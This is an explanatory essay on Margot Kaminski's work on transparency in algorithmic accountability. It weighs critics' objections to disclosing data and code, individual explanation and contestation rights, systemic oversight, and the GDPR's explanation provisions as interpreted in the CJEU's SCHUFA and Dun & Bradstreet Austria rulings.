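# Margot Kaminski on transparency in algorithmic accountability

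## What dispute does Kaminski's chapter enter?

Margot Kaminski is a professor at the University of Colorado Law School who works on privacy law and the law of artificial intelligence (AI). According to her curriculum vitae, she has also directed the privacy programme at Silicon Flatirons, the law school's technology policy centre, since 2017. Her chapter *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* is the fifth (pages 121 to 138) in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, which Woodrow Barfield edited and Cambridge University Press published in October 2020. It takes up a dispute among lawyers and technology scholars over whether opening algorithms to outside view makes the people who use them more accountable.

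Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make or shape decisions about people, such as whom a bank lends to or whom an employer hires. In many of these systems, engineers fit a statistical model to past cases rather than having a programmer write the rule, so traits that accompanied default or dismissal in the past count against the next applicant. Kaminski described a courtroom example in her opening remarks at a 2022 conference, printed in Silicon Flatirons' *Transparency and the Tech Sector Conference* (2023). Since 2012, the Pretrial Services Agency in Washington, DC, has used a program that takes in 70 attributes of a defendant, from criminal history to race. Its developers claim it predicts how likely the defendant is to reoffend before trial or miss the court date. The records behind such predictions reflect earlier police decisions about whom to stop, search and arrest,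 and any bias in those decisions carries over into the predictions.

### Opacity, transparency and accountability

Outsiders may fail to understand a system like this for different reasons. The company that built it may keep the design secret. If the company publishes the design, most people still cannot read computer code. And some systems are hard for even their builders to understand, because a deep learning model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason that a person could recognise. A court order can end secrecy and an expert can read the code, but neither makes the model less complicated. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, a critical study of transparency as an ideal, give the example of Google's photo app, which tagged Black people as gorillas. The engineers had total access to the system but still could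 not say precisely where the error arose.

Transparency means giving someone information about an algorithm, the people and organisation behind it, or a decision it made. Accountability also requires arrangements that make those who build or use the algorithm justify it and face consequences if they cannot. The ethicist Deborah Johnson (2022) complains that public discussion has focused on algorithms and their opacity, when accountability is a social practice that involves actors, shared norms, and forums to which the actors must answer. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) similarly argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience.

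The Washington program shows how transparency can fall short of accountability. Kaminski, drawing on a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the Silicon Flatirons conference that the tool now undergoes periodic testing. After an independent review, its operators gave more weight to recent criminal charges and less to proxies such as the likelihood of arrest. The program also had a validation study and a report on predictive bias. It was still about 7% more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Scrutiny improved the tool, but knowing that a disparity exists does not settle who has to justify it, or what happens to them if they can't.

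### Four criticisms in one paragraph

Kaminski opens *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* with the arguments of transparency's critics. They say that releasing data can be harmful, that releasing source code won't be useful, and that individual explanations of AI decisions don't empower people and distract from better ways of governing. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, for instance, judged in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy for algorithmic harms. The critics also expect exceptions for corporate secrecy to keep useful information from getting out. Kaminski replies that critics attack transparency's efficacy and "with the next [breath] they defang it".

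Many people first thought of the objections about data and code, because "open the black box" sounds like a demand for those two things. These objections deserve a close look before Kaminski's reply.

### What releasing data would do

The technology scholar danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, argued against releasing data in remarks for a European Parliament roundtable in November 2016, which the institute published as *Transparency ≠ Accountability*. Her example is Facebook's News Feed, which compares each user's clicks and likes with everyone else's. Each person's results are therefore statistically relative to other people's, though users tend to assume that a personalised feed depends on their own data alone. If a regulator forced Facebook to hand over the ranking algorithm, boyd argues, the regulator would learn nothing without the data, and demanding the data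 would violate users' privacy.

This is a good argument against putting the data on the open web, but a much weaker one against letting anyone see it at all. In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Eli Talbert, a data scientist with the US military's special operations command, points to the US Census Bureau's research data centres, where researchers work with restricted records in secure surroundings and the records never become public. A company could also publish its error rates for different groups without exposing any one user's history, at least where the groups are large.

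The claim that an outsider would know "nothing" is also too strong, as another of boyd's examples shows. Retailers told programmers to write scheduling software that spread labour out as efficiently as possible. Workers got erratic hours and double shifts without sleep, and their children suffered. The problem, boyd says, is how retailers deploy the software, what goal it maximises and who has the power to adjust it. All of that is information about the system. A shop worker or a labour inspector could learn a great deal from a one-page statement of the goal, which would contain nobody's personal data.

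Ananny and Crawford consider a wider range of harms. Openness can inhibit honest conversation and expose vulnerable people to intimidation by powerful and hostile authorities. Marginalised groups have often needed privacy to debate and plan at all. Companies make a commercial version of this argument when they resist disclosure to protect their investments, or to stop people from learning enough to cheat the system. But the two scholars direct this objection at *full* transparency, which means disclosing everything with no idea of why any given part should be public. Elsewhere in the article, they warn against a false choice between complete secrecy and total openness. They contrast WikiLeaks, which acquired the entire Afghan War Logs database and accepted some redaction only when its journalistic partners demanded it, with Edward Snowden, who let journalists he trusted decide what the public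 needed to see.

The worry about cheating has since become more prominent. Talbert observes that once people began to understand credit scoring, an industry grew up to raise scores without making anyone more creditworthy, and that search engines led to a similar trade in web pages designed to rank highly. He thinks disclosure to the people being scored is risky when three conditions are all met: they have strong incentives to game the system, they have the technical capacity to work out how inputs affect the result, and the system measures something other than the outcome it is meant to achieve. The last condition is important because disclosure can otherwise encourage the behavior the system is meant to promote. For example, a lender that reveals that it counts missed payments gives borrowers a reason to pay on time.

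Two of the objections to disclosure are hard to hold together. If people can use disclosed information to game a system, it can't also be true that code and data are useless to all outsiders. The obvious way to reconcile the two objections is to say that a search optimisation firm can exploit details that would mean nothing to a rejected loan applicant. That seems right, but it means that whether a disclosure is useless depends on who receives it.

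### What source code would show

To argue against releasing code, boyd cites Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the freely available software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on for security. The flaw entered the code in 2011 and nobody identified it for two and a half years, until 2014, although anyone could read the source and thousands of first-rate computer scientists worked with it regularly. Everyone agreed on what the software ought to do, and many businesses had a financial interest in its working. The example is well chosen because these conditions were so favourable to finding the flaw. People often disagree about what a hiring or sentencing algorithm should do, such as whether it should treat everyone equally or correct past inequality, so readers of its code wouldn't know what counts as a bug.

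Heartbleed shows that public code does not guarantee that anyone will notice a fault, but not that public code makes no difference. Somebody did find the flaw, and boyd has no comparison with closed software, where a similar mistake might have lasted longer or come to light only after an attack. The analogy is also imperfect, because a hole in security software may leave no visible trace until someone exploits it. A lender that turns down one group too often leaves a record of refusals, which an investigator can count without reading the code. Kaminski told the Silicon Flatirons audience that the journalist Julia Angwin had used public records laws to get information about privately developed risk algorithms for the news organisation ProPublica. Wide criticism of such tools followed Angwin's report.

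Disclosing code has deeper problems than a shortage of attentive readers. According to a post on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, a decision-maker can publish all the code it supposedly used and still have made the decision on a whim, since publication does not prove that the code ran. The post adds that nobody can predict, even in principle, how every possible program will behave in every situation. This is a theorem of computer science, but it rules out only a general method for every program, and people can still analyse a particular one. The point about machine learning is more damaging, because the programmers' code mostly describes how to fit a model, and the model may not behave as its makers believe. Even the code together with the data that went into it will often fail to explain the basis for a decision.

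Ananny and Crawford add that code, training data and test data together show a system at only one moment, and a system that keeps learning from its users may have changed before anyone finishes reading them. Some important information is never stored. A program could compute a proxy for a person's race, hold it in memory briefly and discard it, leaving nothing for a freedom of information request to retrieve. A firm can also comply by giving inspectors too much to read, as when an organisation prints its records onto hundreds of reams of paper. A philosophical objection underlies these practical ones. Ananny and Crawford argue that an algorithmic system is an assemblage of code, people, institutions and habits, and that no one learns how it works by looking inside one of its parts. They would have investigators look across the whole system.

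These arguments are close to decisive against the proposal that governments need only publish source code, but they are much weaker against demands for other kinds of records. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman (2018), in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, agree that meaningful transparency will not usually require the code that runs a predictive model. They ask instead that governments keep records of what an algorithm is for and how they implemented and validated it, and that contractors tell the public agency enough about how they developed it. An auditor who had such records and could rerun the system on logged cases could also address much of the worry that the published code was never the code in use. Ananny and Crawford do not want to abandon transparency either. They describe its limits as starting points for building better forms of accountability, and one of the questions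 they pose about any system is what good comes from seeing it.

### Do the critics contradict themselves?

Kaminski's retort concerns the way critics combine doubts that transparency works with predictions that secrecy will undermine it. The two claims are logically compatible. Someone can believe that published code would help nobody and also that companies will withhold the documents that would help. Lawyers often argue in the alternative this way. The critics are also many different people, so one scholar may doubt the value of disclosure while another expects companies to evade it, without either being inconsistent.

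The charge is stronger if it focuses on the word "useful". A critic who predicts that corporate secrecy will keep useful information from getting out accepts that such information exists, and so can no longer say that transparency fails by its nature. It fails because of a large exception, and legislatures and courts decide how large that exception is. Kaminski told the Silicon Flatirons conference, for example, that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had found no due process right to inspect the source code of a risk assessment tool, and had relied on a warning to judges instead. Another court might have ruled differently. Brauneis and Goodman think that over-broad claims of trade secrecy are a problem but not the biggest obstacle, and that the law already requires agencies and courts to treat such claims as a limited exception. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*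 attributes opacity in government AI as much to the central role that law gives private vendors as to technical sophistication.

A critic could reply that if a legal choice always goes the same way, reformers might as well treat it as fixed. Ananny and Crawford cite the data broker industry, which buys and sells personal information and has so far withstood calls for openness. If companies can win the same exception in every new statute, reformers who count on a narrow exception will rarely get one. This argument is serious, but it is a forecast about politics and needs evidence about what legislatures and courts actually do. It also doesn't apply to opacity that comes from complexity. No statute can make a deep learning model legible, though a statute could forbid judges to use an illegible one.

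Kaminski seems to be right about critics who treat secrecy as a reason to give up on transparency, but wrong about those who cite it to warn the people drafting the rules.

### What Kaminski would defend

Cambridge University Press makes only the chapter's opening paragraph public, so the account of Kaminski's position here and below draws on her companion works. The closest in subject is *Binary Governance* (Kaminski 2019), an article published a year before the chapter. It describes a literature split over how to address algorithmic decision-making. The split centers on individual rights and on accountability to the public and other non-experts. Kaminski argues that both are good in themselves and also "crucial components of effective governance". She proposes combining due process rights for individuals with oversight of whole systems, which government and companies would share. She contends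 that this shared oversight will fail without some form of accountability to the public and to others with a stake in the outcome.

She also explains why the argument over transparency keeps returning to the same points. *Binary Governance* argues that governing algorithms is hard in significant part because people cannot agree on why to regulate them. A growing body of work aims to prevent error, bias and discrimination, but ignores or passes quickly over concerns about human dignity and the legitimacy of decisions. If she is right, many of the objections above address only some of the reasons for transparency. Heartbleed, for example, is evidence about whether openness helps people find mistakes, but not about whether an employer owes a rejected applicant a reason.

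Kaminski's support for transparency is qualified. At the Silicon Flatirons conference she granted that it can be "a Band-Aid rather than a cure", that it can be a first step towards regulation that never follows, and that it can conflict with privacy and data security. She also credited it with exposing systemic practices, shaming companies into changing their behaviour and prompting regulators to make policy. It can also help the public monitor regulators, who might otherwise fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. And people cannot challenge an automated decision, she said, without knowing how it was made.

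## Who needs to know what about an algorithm, and why?

A rejected borrower, a bank regulator and a voter would use information about a lending algorithm in different ways. The information each should get depends on the reasons for regulating the algorithm. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski sorts these reasons into three kinds of concern. Dignitary concerns are about respect for people as free individuals, justificatory concerns are about whether decisions rest on legitimate grounds, and instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error, bias and discrimination.

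### Three reasons to regulate

Kaminski considers the instrumental reason dominant. If a hiring program reproduces old prejudices, regulators should find and correct them, often through technical requirements, audits or oversight boards. These tools suit the problem because bias shows up across many decisions and may not be visible in any single one.

Kaminski distinguishes three versions of the dignitary concern. The first, largely European, is that letting a machine decide about a person treats that person as an object. The second, which she thinks appeals across cultures, is that it is wrong to judge people by the categories they fall into, as when a lender turns down a careful payer because people with similar shopping habits defaulted. The third, most familiar to Americans, is about autonomy. Profiling narrows the choices people see, and those who don't know that someone is targeting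 them, or why, are open to manipulation. She thinks this fear explains much of the anger at Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that targeted US voters before the 2016 election.

These versions do not support transparency equally. If it is degrading for a machine to judge a person at all, explaining the judgment won't help, and the remedy is a human decision-maker. The worry about manipulation is a stronger reason for transparency because it is directly about secrecy.

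Justificatory concerns are about whether the whole decision-making system is legitimate, and Kaminski links them to the rule of law. Her example is a driver who speeds on the way to the hospital. A human official can see that the hospital matters even if no rule mentions it. A machine may not treat it as relevant, so it can measure the speed perfectly and still reach a decision that few people would defend.

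Kaminski concludes that no single regulatory approach can meet all three concerns. An audit might show that a lender's errors are rare and evenly spread, but rejected applicants might still not learn why they were refused or get a chance to point out what the model missed. She thinks only individual rights can *fully* address the dignitary and justificatory concerns.

### The refused applicant

An invented example shows the difference between information about a lender's decisions overall and information about one applicant's refusal. The lender receives 10,000 applications. It refuses 1,200 of the 6,000 applicants in group A (20%) and 1,400 of the 4,000 in group B (35%). It writes to one refused applicant that her debts take up 48% of her income, above its limit of 43%.

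She needs to know before the decision that software will help to make it, and what data it will use. With the refusal she needs the figures about her, the limit, and instructions for appealing, all in ordinary language and early enough for an appeal to save the purchase she had planned. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, call the aim of such individual rights "legibility": the person who invokes them should be able to understand the system. (The GDPR is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018.)

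The applicant can use this letter to check the lender's arithmetic. Suppose she earns $4,000 a month. The lender must then have counted $1,920 in monthly debt payments. If that includes $250 for a car loan she has already paid off, the true total is $1,670, just under 42% of her income, and the lender has broken its own rule. She might instead accept the figures and ask for an exception because one of her loans has a single payment left. This is the same kind of argument the speeding driver makes, and she has to make it to someone with the authority to depart from the rule.

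Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose giving her a legal right to make such arguments, in addition to systemic regulation. They model it on due process, the legal tradition that entitles people to notice and a hearing. Their four basic designs vary in two respects. A legislature can write a precise rule, for instance that the applicant has 30 days to complain and the lender 14 days to answer, or state only that she may contest the decision and leave the details for later. It can also guarantee a procedure alone, or add substantive grounds for a challenge, such as inaccurate data. According to the summary of their article in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), a good mechanism includes meaningful notice and explanation, human review and a way to correct wrong decisions. The vaguer designs look risky when the decision-maker is a company,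 since the lender might end up writing the procedure for complaints against itself.

Even a clear explanation may not be enough to win a challenge to an algorithmic decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a loan applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio is too high but cannot verify the data, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The letter in the invented example is more informative, since it gives the number and the limit, but it doesn't show whether the lender waived the limit for other people. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. The gap probably overstates the effect of access. Stewart, who coded all the cases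 alone, says it almost certainly reflects selection effects, and strong cases may attract the lawyers who know how to get evidence. Access also didn't help in six cases against online platforms, where US law shielded the companies from liability.

Stewart's remedy is to let people rerun the decision with different inputs and see what changes. The applicant could enter $1,670 and find out whether the system would have approved her.

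### Is the right to an explanation an illusion?

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale doubt that many people would use such rights well. They warn of a "transparency fallacy" and compare it to online consent, where people tick a box to accept a privacy policy they haven't read and couldn't negotiate. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and even those who have them may not get one meaningful enough to help. *Enslaving the Algorithm*, a later article by Edwards and Veale (2018), calls the result an illusion of remedy.

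Edwards and Veale also argue that algorithmic harms typically come from how systems classify groups, while data protection law gives its remedies to individuals. All 2,600 of the lender's refusal letters could be accurate, and every applicant could understand hers, without anyone learning that the lender refuses group B far more often than group A. They would rather systems were designed better from the outset, and that regulators and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had the power to review a system as a whole.

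Kaminski answered them in a 2018 review for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work. She praised their guide to the other tools in the GDPR but objected to their "almost offhand dismissal" of individual transparency, which she argued helps make decisions legitimate and respectful of the people they affect. An applicant can be owed reasons even if those reasons never change the outcome. *Binary Governance* adds an instrumental argument, that the press and NGOs can combine individual disclosures into an account of a whole system. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) also value individual challenges as a way to discover systemic errors. If a faulty data feed caused the error about the paid-off car loan, one complaint could uncover hundreds of wrong refusals.

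The argument from dignity seems right, but it is weakest for the people Edwards and Veale have in mind, who never read the letter or can't act on it. A right that someone doesn't use may still give her some standing against the lender, but it may also make a bad system look respectable.

Kaminski concedes that linking disclosures will be costly and slow, but in the lender's case even unlimited effort would not reveal the disparity. An NGO that collected every refusal letter would count 1,200 from group A and 1,400 from group B, which looks almost even. To see the disparity, it would have to divide each count by the number of applicants in that group, which the letters don't include.

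### The auditor behind closed doors

An auditor with the totals can see that the lender refused 20% of applicants in group A and 35% in group B. At group A's rate, it would have refused 800 applicants in group B instead of 1,400. These figures are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove discrimination, because more applicants in group B may have debts above the limit. To find out, the auditor needs the individual records so she can compare applicants with similar debts and incomes, check whether staff waived the limit more often for one group, and see whether borrowers just under the 43% limit repaid equally well in both groups.

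The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so nobody can count the good borrowers it turned away, even with the full records. A regulator could ask the lender to approve a small random sample of applicants above the limit and follow their repayments, though some of those loans would go bad.

The overseer's information can therefore be far more technical than the applicant's, and the overseer needs it at different times: before the lender launches the system, at intervals afterwards, and whenever the model or the limit changes. Giving the overseer this information mainly serves the instrumental concern, because a regulator that finds a fault can order the lender to fix it for everyone, including people who never complained.

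De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, would for now give full transparency only to oversight bodies. He starts from the position that everything should be open to everyone, then retreats as he considers the objections. He argues that total openness works for hotel rankings, because owners who know that cleanliness counts will clean their rooms more thoroughly. But predictive models rely on indirect signs, such as credit card use, which people can game. Disclosure can also stigmatise, since publishing that a model treats race as a warning sign suggests to others that something is wrong with the group. Companies will also fight to protect their models from competitors, so de Laat settles for inspection by boards bound to secrecy.

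He thinks affected individuals should get a full explanation of decisions made about them, and he would open models to the public once engineers can make them intelligible and hard to manipulate. He prefers intelligible models even if they are somewhat less accurate. His main disagreement with Kaminski is about public access.

In her Jotwell review of Edwards and Veale, Kaminski warned that if government and companies share regulation without public oversight, the system may be subject to capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry. At the least, it would lose feedback from civil society and outside experts. Her warning also applies to a secret board, which is an obvious candidate for capture because outsiders cannot tell whether an algorithm passed on its merits or because the inspection was lenient.

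This is a good reason to publish something, but it doesn't determine what. Kaminski's warning doesn't answer de Laat's point about gaming, and publishing a model's every input could well make its predictions worse. But de Laat objects mostly to open datasets and models. The lender could publish its refusal rates, its debt limit and the auditor's findings while keeping the rest of the model confidential. The danger of stigma would remain, because some readers would take a 35% refusal rate as proof that people in group B are bad with money. Publishing the auditor's explanation with the rates would reduce that danger, but probably not remove it.

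### Who decides that 43% is the right limit?

The applicant can show that the lender misapplied the limit, and the auditor can show what the limit does, but neither can determine by calculation where it should be set. A lower limit protects the lender from losses and some borrowers from debts they can't afford, but it also shuts out people who would have repaid. To judge that trade-off, the public needs to know who chose 43% and for what purpose, roughly what would happen at 40% or 50%, and how refusals are distributed across different groups. It needs this information while the choice is still open, and again when there are results.

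The form of public information matters a good deal. The lender could truthfully announce that it approves 80% of group A and 65% of group B, and a critic could truthfully say that it refuses group B 1.75 times as often. With the four original counts, a reader can check both statements. People who dislike what they find can lobby legislators or take their business elsewhere. Kaminski counts market responses like the latter, along with naming and shaming, as soft forms of accountability. Public information mainly serves the justificatory concern, though outsiders may also notice errors that the overseers missed.

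Pamuk (2025), a political theorist who writes about algorithms in government, argues in *Beyond Transparency* that officials owe the public a "system-level justification". They should defend the system's goal, how they trained it to pursue that goal, how well the training worked, and the system's effects on society, by standards that citizens settle through politics. Explaining a single result, or disclosing how the model weighs its inputs, leaves most of this out. Disclosure can also shift power to the experts who interpret it, often contractors from the companies that built the system.

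Her best case is the formula that assigned grades for A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, after the government cancelled them because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. Advice to one student on how to earn a better grade would not have revealed this pattern. According to Pamuk, the government's explanation of its choices, including its wish to limit grade inflation, let the public trace the unfairness to particular decisions. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. But the students already had their grades, and the downgrades alone might have caused the protests, so it is hard to say how much the government's justification contributed.

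She contrasts this with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score the risk that a child will be maltreated. The county released much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased, and Pamuk complains that officials have never defended their choices in a forum that reaches the families most affected.

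Pamuk also has a deeper objection to individual explanations than the complaint that people can't use them. Explanations like "bring your debts below 43% and you will get the loan" help people get what they want, but they also give the system more power over how people live. If a child protection agency told parents what its algorithm required before they could have their child back, they would have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice made sense to them.

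Kaminski can accept much of this, since she too thinks that systemic regulation fails without accountability to the public. Her scheme also protects the person whose case went wrong. Even if citizens debated the 43% limit and approved it, the applicant with the phantom car loan would still have a justified complaint. Kaminski and Urban's right to contest also partly answers Pamuk's worry about obedience, because it lets people dispute a decision as well as comply with it. How well it answers that worry depends on how the right is designed. A purely procedural right might let the applicant correct the lender's arithmetic but still leave her to pay off her debts as instructed. She can dispute the limit itself only if the law gives her grounds to.

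The lender is a difficult case for both scholars. Pamuk argues that citizens can demand a justification because government sets up its systems in their name, but a private bank does not act in their name. Kaminski's concerns extend more easily to companies, since a bank can treat a person as an object as readily as an agency can. But her justificatory concern draws on the rule of law, a doctrine about public power. It is fairly clear why a bank should give a refused applicant its reasons, but less clear why it should have to defend its debt limit to people who never applied for a loan.

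## How does transparency fit into a wider system of regulation?

Under the kind of regulation Kaminski favours, a private bank helps to write its own rules. Her proposals therefore suggest one reason for the bank to answer to outsiders, even though it doesn't act in their name. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski proposes combining due process rights for individuals with systemic governance, the oversight of whole systems. She would achieve the systemic part through collaborative governance, in which government and companies share the work of setting, applying and checking rules.

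### Why collaboration needs outsiders

In a collaborative system, a legislature might set a broad goal, such as avoiding unfair discrimination, and leave companies to work out how to meet it. Companies would agree on a code of conduct or apply for certification, and a regulator would approve the code and step in when it fails. This approach is attractive because companies know their own software better than officials do, and may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. But Kaminski's definition includes the condition that collaborative governance, at its best, changes how companies make decisions "while maintaining the legitimacy, efficacy and public-interest orientation of public governance".

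If only the company and the regulator take part, it is hard to see what would ensure that condition is met. The company has an interest in reading "unfair" narrowly, and the regulator depends on the company for much of its information. Besides the risk of capture, Kaminski sees a threat to the substance and legitimacy of the rules. A tenants' group may know of a harm that neither the company nor the regulator has thought of, and people who had no say in a rule have less reason to accept it.

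The GDPR is Kaminski's main example of a system with both parts, and she thinks it has this flaw. It mostly provides for collaboration between regulators and the companies they regulate, which she suggests may partly reflect the relative weakness of civil society in the EU. Individual rights therefore have to serve the person who invokes them and also supply some of the outside scrutiny that the rest of the system lacks. Kaminski notes that the public may find one person's account of discrimination easier to understand than an agency's statistics. Campaigners could combine such accounts with documents they obtain under freedom of information laws.

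This is a fragile substitute for public oversight, because the legitimacy of the whole system then depends on whether refused applicants ask questions and are willing to publicise the answers. Freedom of information laws generally cover only documents that public bodies hold, so people could request a bank's files only if a regulator had copies, and the regulator might still withhold them as commercially confidential.

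Kaminski expects the two parts of her scheme to complement each other at times and conflict at others. Appeals could cause a conflict, for example, if a lender's staff grant exceptions to applicants who complain. Each exception may be fair to the person who gets it, but confident, well-advised applicants probably complain more often, so the exceptions could widen a disparity that an auditor is trying to close.

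In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri describe how privacy and AI law has recently moved towards giving the groups that a system affects a part in governing it. The more the law does this, the less it will have to rely on individual rights to make up for missing public oversight.

### Who learns what under the GDPR

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out what a company must tell the people whose data it uses. If it makes significant decisions about them by purely automated means, it must disclose this and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for them. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person directly, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for the information. Journalists, consumer groups and others who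 ask have no right to it, though the person who receives it can pass it on. Article 12 requires plain and concise language, which suits an ordinary reader but may leave an expert with little to test.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Recital 71, in the law's preamble, adds an explanation of the decision to these safeguards, all of which belong to the individual.

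The word "solely" could leave out many people, because a company can say an employee made the final decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts high-risk processing. The company has to describe its plans, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks, so the assessment probably contains much of what an outsider would want to know about the system as a whole. Kaminski argues in *Binary Governance* that an impact assessment should be a conversation between the company, the regulator and third parties, such as affected people or civil society organisations.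 Under the GDPR, however, companies use it largely internally or, at most, in talks with regulators, and neither the refused applicant nor the public has a right to read it.

A regulator can see far more than anyone else outside the company. Article 58 lets it demand all the information it needs for its work, and Article 54 binds its staff to professional secrecy. However, in her Jotwell review of Edwards and Veale's article, Kaminski reports that they acknowledge data protection authorities are often badly short of money and staff. A regulator may therefore lack the capacity to examine the information it has a right to demand.

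### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

For several years, much of the legal writing about algorithms and the GDPR focused on whether people can demand an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but Article 22 does not. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create binding duties on their own, so sceptics concluded that people have only a right to general information about how a system works. On that reading, a lender would have to say that it compares debts with income, but not why it refused a particular applicant.

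In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that the binding text was enough. They argued that the right to "meaningful information" in Articles 13 to 15 is a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They wanted courts to interpret it by its function, so that people would get at least the information they need to exercise their other rights.

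In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) also concludes that the GDPR includes a right to explanation. In her earlier Jotwell review, she noted that the latest official guidance seemed to support this right, on the ground that people need an explanation to contest a decision. But she thinks the dispute over the right has obscured the GDPR's wider system of accountability.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, go further and call the whole debate misguided. They argue that an explanation of how a model works is valuable only if it helps hold an institution accountable, because what matters is why the rules are as they are. They want companies to justify their design choices and commercial aims to regulators with enough information, resources and power, not just to individuals, who have little of these.

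This argument explains persuasively who can get a biased system fixed, but it is less satisfying about democracy, which Gillis and Simons treat as the main reason accountability matters. They grant that central banks and financial regulators hold others to account without being democratic, and they quote a warning that such institutions can "create veils of legitimacy that mask abuses". They set the problem aside as a separate challenge, though they fault the GDPR for having no satisfactory account of democratic oversight. Kaminski can't postpone the problem this way, because she holds that collaborative regulation needs public accountability to work.

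### Explanations in layers

The GDPR separates the person entitled to an explanation from the document that describes the system, and Kaminski's work with the law professor Gianclaudio Malgieri tries to connect them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* calls on companies to use the assessment they already have to carry out as a source of "multi-layered explanations". The conference version, *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR* (Malgieri and Kaminski, 2020), lists the layers: general information about the algorithm, explanations of how it treats groups, and a legal justification of each individual decision. For a lender, these might be the purpose of its debt limit, the refusal rates of different groups, and the reasons for refusing one applicant.

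The two scholars see explanation as a circular process rather than a static statement. For example, a run of similar complaints could lead the company to revise its assessment, and the revision would then change what it tells the next applicant. They also argue that the assessment can count as one of the "suitable" safeguards that Article 22 requires. If so, a careless assessment would weaken the protection the company owes each person it makes decisions about.

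The group layer seems the most useful addition, since it contains facts that no individual letter would reveal. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because the company writes the assessment and chooses which groups to compare and how to measure their treatment. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest features for a model assessment, which could limit this freedom if regulators adopted them. But they largely call on companies to do more with the assessment process than the GDPR clearly requires, and companies with a lot to hide have especially little reason to do so.

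More recent work also treats individual explanations as one of several safeguards. Mike (2026), writing in the Masaryk University Journal of Law and Technology, concludes that techniques for explaining AI are legally necessary for people to contest decisions under Article 22, but insufficient without real human oversight, rights of challenge and impact assessments.

### Can a company keep its formula secret?

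Any of these duties could become useless if companies were free to invoke trade secrets. The GDPR is ambiguous on this. Recital 63 states that a person's right of access should not harm trade secrets, but also that protecting them must not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The leading decision on the conflict is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it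 sent her indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

CK still got no information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. She challenged that decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what she would need. The expert said she would need the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was accurate. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

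The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It relied partly on Recital 71, and partly on the argument that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if its system is complex. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain the contradiction between the good score it had sent her and the bad one it had apparently used.

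The judges held that a company which believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Less than two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment and what it meant for credit scoring.

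For decisions that fall under Article 22, the judgment largely settles the right-to-explanation dispute in favour of Kaminski's side. It also supports her view that secrecy need not prevent transparency, since a company can no longer decide for itself what is too secret to disclose. But CK is not guaranteed access to the formula or the comparison scores. She has a right to check that the agency's data about her are correct, but a regulator or judge who has seen the secret material may have to check that the agency used the data as it described. The ruling also gives the public no new right to information, and it came more than five years after CK first won in court over a €10 phone contract.

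### Explanation as a substitute for disclosure

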